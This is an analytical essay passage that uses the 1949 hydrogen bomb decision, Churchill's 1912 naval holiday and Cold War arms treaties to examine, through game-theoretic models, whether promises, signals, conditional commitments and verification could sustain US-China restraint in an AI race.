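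In his 1990 memoirs, Sakharov wrote that Stalin and his circle understood the hydrogen bomb's potential and could not have been dissuaded from building it. He thought they would have seen an American halt as either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on to exploit it in both cases. His testimony is important because he knew the Soviet programme from the inside and had no wish to excuse the Americans. But he was a young physicist then, with no part in Stalin's decisions. He was also judging an American decision to abandon or suspend work, which would have been easier to exploit than a mutual ban that the United States would leave at the first Soviet test.

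Stalin also had a military reason to refuse a ban on the hydrogen bomb. The United States had far more atomic bombs, and a ban appealed to Americans partly because it would have preserved that lead. McMahon recognized the Soviet incentive in 1949, writing that if the Soviet leaders thought they could not match American production of atomic bombs, their logical strategy was to excel in hydrogen bombs. Opponents of the weapon said the Soviet Union had only two or three cities large enough to need one, and McMahon put Moscow at about 120 square miles and Leningrad at about 110.

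Stalin might have accepted a ban if he feared an American hydrogen bomb more than he wanted his own, or if he thought he could prepare in secret. He died in March 1953, five months before the Soviet Union first tested a thermonuclear device. Even if he had signed a ban intending to break it, his successors might have inherited it before they were ready to break it. They accepted a ban on atmospheric tests without inspectors in 1963, though by then both countries had the hydrogen bomb.

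### What waiting would have cost

How much trust restraint required depended on what the United States would lose if the Soviet Union broke its word. Let L be what a country loses by restraining alone instead of racing too, and G what it gains from mutual restraint compared with racing alone. The assurance threshold is then

L/(L + G).

The threshold would be 50% if L were equal to G, and 10% if L were one ninth of G. The Joint Chiefs thought L was enormous, since they called being without the weapon intolerable. Strauss later said that if the United States had waited for the Soviet test, it might never have had time to catch up.

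Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, took the opposite view. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York (1975) judged that Oppenheimer's committee had been basically correct. In *The Advisors*, he compared the tests the two countries carried out. He concluded that even if the Americans had done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test, they would have had plenty of time to match the Soviet programme, and their much larger atomic stockpile would have protected them in the meantime.

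The dates make this plausible. The United States took 33 months from Truman's order to its first full-scale test. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear device in August 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. If the Americans had started in August 1953 and taken the same 33 months, they would have tested in May 1956, six months after the Soviet Union.

York had the benefit of hindsight. Officials in 1949 could not have known that the Soviet Union would take another six years to build a hydrogen bomb. They had just been wrong by three years about the Soviet atomic bomb, and Strauss warned Truman that a Soviet hydrogen programme might already be "well along to completion". Still, the committee's majority had told them that the atomic stockpile would be an adequate reply to one.

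Merely proposing a ban would have had far smaller drawbacks than the long wait York considered. The United States had no full-scale design to test before 1952, so Truman could have ordered the research and spent 1950 and 1951 negotiating without delaying the test. The main drawbacks would have been political. He would have had to defend talks with Stalin to a hostile Congress, and Americans might have found it harder to resume the race after a failed negotiation.

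Bundy accepts York's technical case but thinks no president could have survived a Soviet breakthrough after choosing to stay out of the race. He thinks Truman was right to build the bomb, given the choice Truman's officials presented. Bundy was not a disinterested judge of the alternative, a ban, because he had been secretary to the 1952 panel. But he argues only that Truman's government should have explored the idea, not that Stalin would have accepted a ban or that one would have lasted.

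### How the option disappeared

Both the officials who wanted the weapon and the advisers who most opposed it helped reduce the question to whether to build it or renounce it unilaterally. Strauss and the Joint Chiefs argued against "unilateral" renunciation, which is what the committee's majority proposed. Bundy suspects that Oppenheimer's disgust at the lobbying for the bomb drove him to this position. On 21 October Oppenheimer thought exploring the weapon was unavoidable, but nine days later he opposed developing it at all. He may also have had a tactical reason. That autumn he warned the diplomat George Kennan that any arms-control plan less strict than the existing American one would cause too much dispute for the government to approve it in time.

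The existing American plan for international control repeatedly hindered the alternative. Adrian Fisher, a State Department lawyer, said in November 1949 that the plan's "ghost" would haunt any different proposal. McMahon objected that an uninspected pledge would repudiate three years of American policy, and Ferguson made much the same objection to Bush in 1952. Truman publicly promised to continue work on the bomb only until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. This sounded open to agreement, but the Soviet Union had already rejected the American plan. Nobody in these exchanges showed that detecting a hydrogen bomb test required the same inspection as detecting a hidden stock of atomic bombs.

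Truman asked his three advisers whether the Soviets could build the weapon. The Joint Chiefs had written that it might be within Soviet capability. Strauss listed Soviet technical competence among his premises, and to conclude that the Soviets would build the bomb, he added that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to give it up on moral grounds. That was a fair reply to other advisers who hoped the United States could lead by example, but it did not answer Fermi and Rabi. The pledge they proposed could have appealed to Soviet self-interest, and a violation could be detected from the radioactive cloud a test would produce. At the State Department's meeting of 3 November, the participants agreed completely on only one point about developing the weapon, which was that Americans must assume the Russians were working on it too. They were right, but they had yet to ask whether the Russians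 would stop if the United States did.

Distrust of the Soviet Union made the alternative seem pointless. In the previous two years the Soviet Union had backed a coup in Czechoslovakia and blockaded Berlin, and the Communists had just won in China. Acheson, Lilienthal and Oppenheimer had all worked on the 1946 plan and seen the Soviet Union reject it. They had reason to favour the deterrence reading of Soviet conduct over the spiral reading, both described in earlier sections.

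Secrecy also kept out people who might have pressed for a better alternative. Kennan, the State Department's chief planner, never knew how many atomic bombs the United States had. The General Advisory Committee had wanted the government to declassify enough for a public statement, but its members kept silent as ordered, while McMahon and other advocates lobbied the president and the Pentagon. As far as Bundy could discover, nobody asked Fermi or Rabi to elaborate on their idea. Truman wanted to decide before newspaper stories forced him to, which left even less time to ask them.

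No American official made the proposal to the Soviet government, and no Soviet official offered one. If Stalin had refused, Truman would have had better evidence that the Soviet Union would build the bomb regardless, though Stalin might have refused only because he thought the offer was a trick. He might also have accepted only to gain time, but a Soviet test would then have exposed the deception. Because neither side asked, historians still cannot tell whether Stalin would have built the hydrogen bomb whatever the Americans did, or built it partly because he expected them to build one.

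## Can promises and signals stop a race without inspection?

If Truman had proposed a mutual ban on the hydrogen bomb, Stalin might have accepted it sincerely or only to gain time, so Truman would have learned very little from the acceptance alone.

### Aumann's objection

The game theorist Robert Aumann turned this doubt into a general objection in 1990. In an assurance game, each side wants the other to hold back, whatever it plans to do itself. In RAND's example with a danger of 30, if the rival holds back instead of racing, a government that also holds back gets 60 instead of 14, and a government that races gets 46 instead of 30. Either government would promise restraint if that might persuade its rival, so the promise doesn't reveal what the government plans to do.

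This doesn't mean governments always break such promises. A government that expected its rival to believe its promise would get 60 by keeping it and 46 by breaking it. But a government that had already decided to race because it distrusted its rival would have made the same promise. Students in laboratory games trusted promises more than Aumann's argument suggests they should, though they usually had much less to gain by lying.

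### Why some governments should sound hostile

Baliga and Sjöström give a partial answer, using a model in which a few governments that always race can lead all the others to race. They then let each government send one non-binding message before it chooses whether to race.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that if peaceful governments sent a soft message and aggressive ones a hard message, a race would be certain whichever messages were sent. A hard message would alarm the rival, so aggressive governments would rather sound peaceful too.

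Their solution has three groups. Take the earlier example, in which racing costs a government between 0 and 1, falling behind loses it 1.5 and racing alone gains it 0.05. Without messages, every government races. With messages, the model also has this equilibrium:

| Type of government | Cost of racing | Share | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Below 0.125 | 12.5% | Soft |
| Fairly tough | 0.125 to 0.375 | 25% | Hard |
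| Normal | Above 0.375 | 62.5% | Soft |

If both messages are hard, both governments show restraint. If one is hard and the other soft, both race. If both are soft, normal governments show restraint and very tough ones race.

Normal and very tough governments both send the soft message because both mainly want the rival to hold back. After a soft message, 62.5% of rivals hold back, compared with 25% after a hard one. The very tough governments then race against the rivals who trusted them.

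Fairly tough governments care most about matching what the rival does. They don't want to pay for a needless race, but they would hate to be the only one not racing. A hard message makes the rival less likely to restrain itself, but it removes all doubt about what the rival will do. For a government whose cost of racing is 0.2, the expected loss is 0.15 after a hard message. After a soft message, the expected loss is 0.17 if the government then races and 0.24 if it trusts a soft reply.

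Hard messages stop racing from spreading because the governments between very tough and normal send them, and so identify themselves. One in six of the governments that send a soft message is very tough. That is enough to make any government with a cost below 0.29 race, but the normal governments all have costs above 0.375.

In this example, messages lower the chance of both sides racing from 100% to 39%. Both restrain 45% of the time, and one races alone 16% of the time. These figures assume that 5% of governments would always race. If only one in a thousand would, the chance of both racing falls below 5%, and both restrain 88% of the time. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the chance of a race approaches zero as such governments become rarer.

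Some peaceful governments still fall behind a rival that lied to them. Baliga and Sjöström show that no exchange of unenforced messages can prevent this without making a race certain, because a government determined to race will never admit it.

### When talk fails

This pattern of messages works only if committed racers are very rare, at most about 5.6% of governments in the example. Both sides must also read the messages in the same slightly odd way, with two hard messages leading to peace and a hard and a soft one leading to a race. Ignoring messages altogether is also an equilibrium, and in it everyone races. The theorem therefore shows only that talk can prevent a race.

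Talk cannot prevent a race in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would race even if it were certain the other would not. Baliga and Sjöström say that their result does not apply if moving first brings a large advantage. If Aschenbrenner is right that a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, promises alone would not stop the AI race.

The model also treats each country as a single person. Baliga and Sjöström point out that extremists in one country might riot to frighten the other country's leader into arming, because they would benefit from the escalation.

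No historical example of soft or hard talk clearly tests the theorem. Baliga and Sjöström describe Hitler's naval agreement of 1935 as the soft message of a very tough government. They suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere when they agreed to the test ban of 1963. Ronald Reagan talked tough, calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. But neither the test ban nor Reagan's agreement depended on words alone. Each country could detect atmospheric tests from outside the other's territory, and in 1987, as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes, the two countries let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

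### Churchill's naval holiday

Britain and Germany had been competing to build dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the time, since 1906. In March 1912 Winston Churchill, Britain's navy minister, proposed that both countries take a "naval holiday" in 1913. He expected Germany to start building three large ships that year and Britain to start five in response. If Germany started none, Britain would not start its five.

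Germany refused, and the Kaiser replied that such arrangements were possible only between allies. Baliga and Sjöström describe the British approach as sincerely soft and the German one as hard, and say the German stance triggered an arms race. The race was already six years old, so it would be more accurate to say the stance prolonged it.

The terms of a pause in battleship building were a bigger obstacle than the risk of secret cheating. Britain had the larger fleet, so a year in which neither country began a ship would have preserved its lead. Cheating was less of a concern because a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that was difficult to hide, and Britain could wait to see whether Germany had started.

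The refusal therefore did not prove that Germany would have kept building under any agreement. Germany might have accepted one that let it catch up, though Britain would have been unlikely to offer that. But Britain gave up almost nothing by making Churchill's proposal, because it would hold back only if Germany did.

### The threat to start racing again

A government can support its promise not to race with a threat to race if its rival does. Abraham and colleagues study this in a second version of RAND's model, in which two countries choose their pace each round until one gets AGI. Under a strategy called "grim trigger", each country holds back until the other races, and then both race permanently.

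Suppose the danger is 10, the small value that made the single-round game a prisoner's dilemma, and ignore any benefits before AGI arrives. A country that cheats has one round before its rival responds. If AGI arrives in that round, the cheating country expects a payoff of 66 instead of 60. If it doesn't, both countries race from then on, and the cheating country expects 50 instead of 60. Let p be the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round. Cheating then has an expected gain of 6(1 − p) and an expected loss of 10p, so the threat of a race deters it if p is above 37.5%.

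The threat is believable because a country whose rival races does better by racing too (50) than by holding back (34). In a game of Chicken, the threat would be less believable because carrying it out would leave the country worse off.

But a country that cheats and gets AGI straight away may never face punishment. The threat of punishment therefore weakens as AGI gets closer, which is when the temptation to cheat matters most.

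Slow detection weakens the threat in the same way. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in each round. A country still does better by keeping its word if its rival would take four rounds to discover cheating, but not if it would take five. The threat fails if both countries know which round will be the last. Neither can punish the other after that round, so both race in it. Neither then has anything to lose by racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both race from the start.

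Countries also earn money from AI while they wait for AGI, and this can undermine an agreement even when AGI is distant. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, so on average nine rounds pass without it. Suppose also that a country that races, alone or alongside its rival, earns one point more per round than it would if both held back. The nine extra points nearly cancel the benefit of avoiding the danger, and cheating becomes slightly better than keeping the agreement.

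*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that this kind of voluntary cooperation between a leading country and a follower can last only for a limited time. In its example of a planned five-year pause between the United States and China, cooperation can last for about 19 months. Doubling the cost of monitoring makes cooperation impossible from the start.

### Promises that wait for other promises

A company may believe that the whole industry is moving too fast and still be afraid to slow down. *Who Can Say No?* points out that a company can slow only its own work. If it pauses alone, it may fall far behind its rivals without making anyone safer.

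A conditional commitment removes the risk of committing to restraint alone. The company promises to hold back once enough named rivals have made the same promise, and carries on as before until they do. Churchill's offer to Germany was a simple version of this.

In RAND's example with a danger of 30, a government that restrains without a conditional commitment needs to be at least 53% sure that its rival will restrain too. If it signs a conditional commitment and its rival refuses, both race and it gets a payoff of 30, which is no worse than if it had never signed. If its rival also signs and both keep their word, each gets 60. A government can therefore sign without any confidence in its rival, and neither has to go first.

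But once the commitment takes effect, a government needs confidence that its rival is restraining itself to keep doing the same. A government that planned to cheat would also sign, because it would get 46 by racing against a restrained rival and only 30 if both raced. Aumann's objection therefore still applies after everyone has signed. Companies may be able to reduce the problem with an enforceable contract. *Who Can Say No?* describes one that would give an outsider the power to stop a company's work, but no court has such power over the United States and China.

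The parties must also decide how many signatures are enough. If ten developers could build the technology and all ten must sign, any one of them can block the agreement. If nine are enough, the tenth can keep racing after the others stop. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. It had not taken effect by 2025 because several of those countries had not ratified it.

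A conditional commitment also doesn't remove a company's reasons to build that are unrelated to its rivals. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with bills of that size would need revenue even if all its rivals stopped.

### Signals that cost something

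A signal can be more convincing than a promise if a liar would not be willing to send it. Kydd, who modeled how a weapons build-up can make a peaceful rival more afraid, applied the same reasoning to reassurance. A state can show that it is not greedy by making a concession that a greedy state would refuse. The concession must also be small enough for a peaceful state to survive if its rival does not respond.

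Suppose a sincere government puts the danger at 30 and a deceitful one puts it at 10. Each can send a signal certain to make its rival hold back. The sincere government would gain 30, because it would get 60 from mutual restraint instead of 30 from a mutual race. The deceitful one would gain only 16, because it would get 66 from racing alone instead of 50. A signal that lowers the sender's payoff by 20 is therefore worth sending only if the government is sincere.

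Signaling stops working if the prize is large enough. If the deceitful government values coming first at 200 instead of 100, it gains 36 by fooling its rival. It would then accept a larger loss to send the signal than the sincere government would, so the rival could not tell them apart, however large a loss the signal required.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, find the same difficulty when they ask how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it gained a decisive advantage. They want to prevent a rival from attacking first, and their proposal would not require the United States to slow down. But such a promise could also weaken the motive to race, because coming second would be less frightening.

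Patell and Guest think a signal is of little use if it would require the same sacrifice from the United States whatever the country did later. An aggressive government would make the sacrifice, wait until it had the advantage and then break its word. It would even have more reason to make the sacrifice than a peaceful government, since it would gain more from avoiding an attack in the meantime.

A government's promise may be more credible if the government would lose something by breaking it. A public pledge puts its reputation at risk, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country would have less need of foreign goodwill. The United States could instead place assets in escrow, to be returned if it kept its promise and forfeited if it didn't. But even a deposit that seems enormous today might be small compared with what a dominant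 country could take.

A government's intentions can also change, because a sincere president may leave office or become less sincere once overwhelming power is within reach. Patell and Guest think regular diplomacy can help by providing fresh evidence of those intentions, although they accept that a government can give private assurances it doesn't mean.

The surest guarantee would be to make the threat impossible, for example by building AI systems that could not or would not help attack another country. But developers do not know how to make AI systems reliably refuse to help with an attack. A rival would also have to check every system it knew about and confirm there were no secret ones, which would require the kind of inspection that signals were meant to replace.

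Patell and Guest are more hopeful about rivals who are uncertain. A government may doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it first, or that the United States would abuse it. Such a government may need only a little reassurance, which several imperfect signals together might provide.

### An agreement with the country in second place

Germany's refusal in 1912 raises a problem for any agreement between unequal rivals, because stopping where they are keeps one of them behind. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement to slow AI development if it would be permanently second. The article favors a mutual deal, but argues that to get one the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling", or slowing China's progress. The most obvious way to do that is to restrict sales of advanced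 chips.

*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reported that Chinese experts saw both sides of the American debate over slowing AI as trying to contain China and preserve American dominance. A state newspaper's choice of experts does not reveal what the Chinese government would accept in private, but it suggests that an offer to freeze current positions would meet suspicion.

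RAND's payoffs show why a country might refuse an agreement even if it feared a race. Suppose the danger is 30 and China thinks it has an even chance of winning. It expects a payoff of 30 from racing, but only 20 from an agreement that guarantees it second place.

An agreement could instead leave each country some chance of coming first, perhaps by letting the follower catch up a little before the limits apply. Whether they can agree on those chances depends partly on how confident each is of winning. With a danger of 10, suppose the United States thinks it would win a race 80% of the time, while China thinks its chance is 50%. The United States would then want at least a 67.5% chance under the agreement, and China at least 37.5%. These add up to 105%, so no agreement can satisfy both, even though both want to avoid the danger. With a danger of 30, the two demands would add up to only 55%,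 so many different agreements could satisfy both.

Pressure could help by lowering China's expectations. If China came to put its chance of winning at 40%, it would settle for 27.5%, and an agreement would be possible even with the small danger. But if the same pressure raised America's estimate of its own chance from 80% to 90%, the United States would demand more, and agreement would again be impossible. Pressure might also convince China that the United States wanted to hold it back no matter what China did.

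Others want to keep trade out of the talks. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiations or any discussion of export controls. Catherine Thorbecke, in a September 2026 column carried by Jewish World Review, argues that existential risks should not become bargaining chips. These approaches would be easier to start and might correct mistaken fears. But because they leave out trade, they would give China less reason to accept a limit it thought was against its interests.

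The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* recommends combining talks with "maximum pressure", but expresses doubt that China is willing to make strong safety commitments and keep them. If so, pressure might get China to sign an agreement without restraining its AI development. An earlier paper, Goldstein and Salib's *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), suggested that the two countries jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. Neither country would then be in second place, but each would have to trust the other not to run a secret project.

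A threat to throttle China's progress can persuade it to slow down only if China expects the United States to carry out the threat if it refuses and hold off if it agrees. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described American technology controls as at a crossroads between dealmaking with China and strict enforcement. China has little reason to agree if it expects the controls to be weak, or to be strict whatever it does.

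## How good must verification be for mutual restraint to hold?

When two governments agree to a limit, whether willingly or under pressure, each must check that the other is keeping to it. This checking is called verification. Methods range from satellite photographs to inspectors inside the other side's buildings, and none catches all cheating. How often verification must catch cheating depends on whether the governments are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma.

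### Reassurance and deterrence

RAND's example with a danger of 30 is an assurance game. In this example, a government does better to hold back once it is about 53% sure that its rival will too. Suppose it is only 40% sure, but can first send inspectors who would catch a racing rival half the time. If they find nothing, its confidence should rise to 57%, which is enough. A government that starts out 20% sure would need inspectors who would catch a racing rival at least 78% of the time.

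Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still prevent a race. Under the payoffs they assume, a government needs to be only 11% sure that its rival will hold back for restraint to be the better choice. They also expect trust to grow as each side sees the other keep the treaty.

If the danger is only 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and an inspection that finds no cheating is not enough. A rival that has kept the agreement so far would still gain by starting to cheat tomorrow, so inspections must remove that gain. As in the previous section's threat to race again, a country gets 60 by keeping the agreement, 66 by racing undetected, and 50 if its rival finds out in time and goes back to racing. Cheating therefore leaves a country worse off on average if the chance that the rival finds out in time is above 37.5%.

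The detection rate needed to deter racing depends on the stakes. In RAND's example, racing gains a country 16 and creates a danger of c, so the required rate is 1 − c/16. This is 75% if the danger is 4 and zero if it is 16, at which point the game becomes an assurance game. A bigger prize raises the rate. If coming first were worth 500 instead of 100, racing would gain a country 96, and its rival would have to catch it 90% of the time. With numbers like these, Aschenbrenner's doubts about a treaty look reasonable.

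A government seldom knows how its rival ranks the outcomes. Unless it is confident that the rival fears the danger, it needs inspections good enough to sustain restraint in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side would rather build even if the other holds back.

False alarms make deterrence harder, because a country that may be accused anyway gains less by complying. If a compliant country had a 10% chance of setting off a false alarm that restarted the race, the detection rate needed to deter cheating would rise from 37.5% to 44%.

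Inspections that deter a calculating rival may still fail to stop a reckless one. At a detection rate of 37.5%, a rival that cheats anyway will succeed 62.5% of the time. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses different payoffs and finds that a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, although 68% of attempts would succeed. Keeping the success rate below 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than the countries in its example would pay for.

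Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that perfect verification is impossible, and that an agreement need only make cheating detectable and its consequences bad enough that each side does better by complying. That standard is right for a rival that weighs the likely consequences before cheating, but a government that could not survive a single successful violation would want a stricter one.

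### Catching a cheat in time

Detection deters cheating only if it leaves time to respond. Breakout time is how long a party that abandons an agreement needs to gain a decisive advantage. In the example above, a country that discovers cheating after this time has passed gets 34, the same as if it had never found out, instead of the 50 it would get by starting to race in time.

Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance each month of discovering a secret project. If breakout takes a year, they have a 72% chance of discovering the project first, well above the 37.5% needed. If it takes three months, they have a 27% chance. If breakout takes six months and the other side needs two months to restart its own programme, inspectors have only four months to raise the alarm, and a 34% chance of doing so.

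The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and it sets its detection deadlines by how soon the material could be used in a bomb. It aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, but allows about a year for uranium that would need further enrichment. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines each of the agency's methods as a possible model for AI.

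Wagman's proposal would also give inspectors more time. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, and would slow or pause specified work when the signs appeared. Inspectors would then be looking for a country that had ignored an early warning, while it was still some way from the dangerous capability.

### Germs and missiles

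The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it gives nobody a right to inspect. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, much of it under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

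In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but they could not prove it from outside the country. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the truth in 1992.

The lack of inspection may also have done harm by leaving Soviet officials to suspect the United States. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet programme as a deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed that the Americans still had a secret programme. He changed his mind when he visited American sites in December 1991. Soviet leaders may have had other reasons for their programme besides this suspicion.

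The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 took the opposite approach. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors checked each side's declared stocks, watched the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles and made visits at short notice. For up to 13 years, each country could also keep inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, made a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like a banned missile's, so satellites alone could not have shown which one was leaving the plant.

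The inspections ended in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile and left the treaty in 2019.

The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) extended on-site inspection to long-range weapons. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the host country kept covered to hide their design. *Agreements Have a Clock* cites a 1989 American assessment that distinguished three tasks in verifying such a treaty: collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time.

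*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin School report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, credits new ways of verifying missiles with helping to make the INF treaty possible. But better inspection is only part of the difference between the missile treaties and the germ treaty. By 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race. Missiles are also large and have no everyday civilian use, whereas a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. And a few hidden missiles would have made little difference, because missiles matter only in large numbers and each superpower kept enough other warheads to withstand that much cheating.

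This likeness also makes inspectors unwelcome. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk.

### What inspectors could check in AI

Katzke and Futerman borrow from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe two tests of whether limits on a technology are easy to verify. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, because inspectors have to look more closely when the two look alike. The second is how much a country's army and economy already depend on the technology, because if they depend on it heavily, inspectors will come across many other secrets.

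AI as a whole does badly on both tests, and Katzke and Futerman expect a treaty covering all of it to fail. They are more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence. Building it would require enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy depends on it yet because it does not exist. They acknowledge that verification would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips.

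The distinction may already be less clear than this suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that a company can use the same chips to serve customers or to train a stronger model, and a photograph of the building does not show which it is doing. Unlike a hydrogen bomb test, a forbidden training run would not be obvious from abroad. Inspectors would have to know where the chips are and what they are computing.

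Harack and colleagues also start with chips. Developers need data, algorithms and computing hardware, and only the hardware is a physical object that inspectors can count and guard. Governments can learn a good deal about one another's data centres and power supplies from satellites and spies, but they need the other side's cooperation to find out what happens on the chips.

Under one scheme in the report, data centres would install simple devices built only for verification, and the countries would set up another data centre that all of them had checked. That centre could run computations to test compliance without exposing anyone's private data.

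Harack and colleagues tested their ideas against pessimistic assumptions, including the two that worry Katzke and Futerman. They assumed that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies would be using AI for secret work. Their verdicts in July 2025 varied with the kind of agreement:

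| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

An agreement to limit training falls in the second row. AI can change a lot in five years, and the work would have to start before governments knew whether they would sign one.

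*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checking, including security features inside the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and ways to get information from staff, such as whistleblower protections. Each layer can be weak if the combination is strong. Six independent layers that each had an 8% chance of catching a cheat would together have a 39% chance, just above the 37.5% in the example. This calculation fails if the method a country uses to fool one layer also fools the others. Baker also warns that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies, and that states could not confidently verify compliance until research advances significantly.

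AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic about what people could do with simple methods. Inspectors would work beside a company's staff, question them, examine the hardware and have access to digital records. An unapproved training run would then, according to the article, be about as easy to hide as an aeroplane taking off in front of an air-traffic controller. That is plausible for declared data centres, but inspectors there would not see a secret one, so governments would still have to account for the chips.

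### Chips that keep the agreement themselves

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes giving each AI chip a second processor, sealed against tampering. This processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, or stop it from doing forbidden work.

Inspectors would oversee the factories and examine perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If a country tampered with 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of them, and if it tampered with about 470, the chance would be 37.5%. This kind of sampling suits a ban on large training runs, which need many chips. It would do little to stop a country from copying a powerful model out of the system, because that might take only one compromised device.

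To find out when an agreement would last, Aarne and Petrie set the value of keeping it at 1 and the value of either defeat or catastrophe at 0. Let U be the value of winning a race, P the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w the first cheat's chance of coming out ahead. The agreement is stable when

U(1 − P)w < 1.

If victory is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and a race has a 10% risk of catastrophe, restraint holds only if a cheat's chance of winning, assuming no catastrophe, is below 74%. Quick detection helps by keeping that chance close to 50%, because the other side can start racing soon after the cheat does. If victory is worth twice as much as the agreement, the limit falls to 56%, so even a short head start is too much. Raising the risk of catastrophe to one third brings the limit back up to 75%.

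In these figures, defeat is no better than catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, which makes cheating more attractive. In their main example, if defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, w would have to be below 68%.

Their analysis also gives a reason to prefer chips that only report violations to chips that prevent them. If chips only report, a country that discovers cheating can immediately use its own chips for forbidden work, so the cheater gains little. But this also leaves both sides with a lot of computing power ready for a sudden and dangerous race. Chips that enforce the rules prevent most cheating, but a country that got around the restrictions would have a large advantage because its rival's chips would still be restricted. A software flaw might let a country unlock huge numbers of its own chips at once, and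 fear of such a flaw could keep states from signing.

Real violations would also be less clear-cut than those in the model. A country might refuse one inspection, or run a small forbidden experiment. If inspectors found one hidden data centre, the other side would wonder how many more there were. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the offender could submit to stricter inspections for a time, which would give both sides an alternative to abandoning the agreement.

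### Why a pause gets harder to police

A pause stops models from improving, but countries may still install chips. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, computing power doubles every six months throughout a pause. A secret project that starts later therefore has more chips and takes less time to overtake the paused leader, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

At the start, the follower is six months behind, but it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. This is because about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from techniques that spread from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. The time needed to catch up then shrinks each month. Inspectors have less time to detect the follower breaking the agreement, so they have to monitor it more closely, and eventually the monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement.

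| Months into the pause | Months the follower would need to catch up | Monitoring needed, as a share of the most the countries would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 57% |
| 6 | 10.3 | 67% |
| 12 | 8.6 | 80% |
| 18 | 7.1 | 97% |
| 24 | 5.7 | 120% |

An alarm ten months after cheating began would be early enough if the cheating started at the beginning of the pause, but too late if it started a year in. The previous section's limit of about 19 months on cooperation is the point at which the last column reaches 100%. The limit falls to about 11 months if a country needs two months to restart its own programme after an alarm, or if computing power doubles every three months instead of six.

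Restraint is harder to maintain between closely matched rivals. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and the countries would never agree to pay for it. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible. In the main example, the pause could be extended to about 25 months if both sides did the same safety research and verified that too, because each would then gain more from keeping the agreement.

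In the model, the follower's catch-up time shrinks only because its research capacity keeps growing, so another remedy is an agreement that also freezes the number of chips. The catch-up time would then stop shrinking. Inspectors who were already counting chips could check such a limit. Companies would object, because they need more chips to serve more customers.

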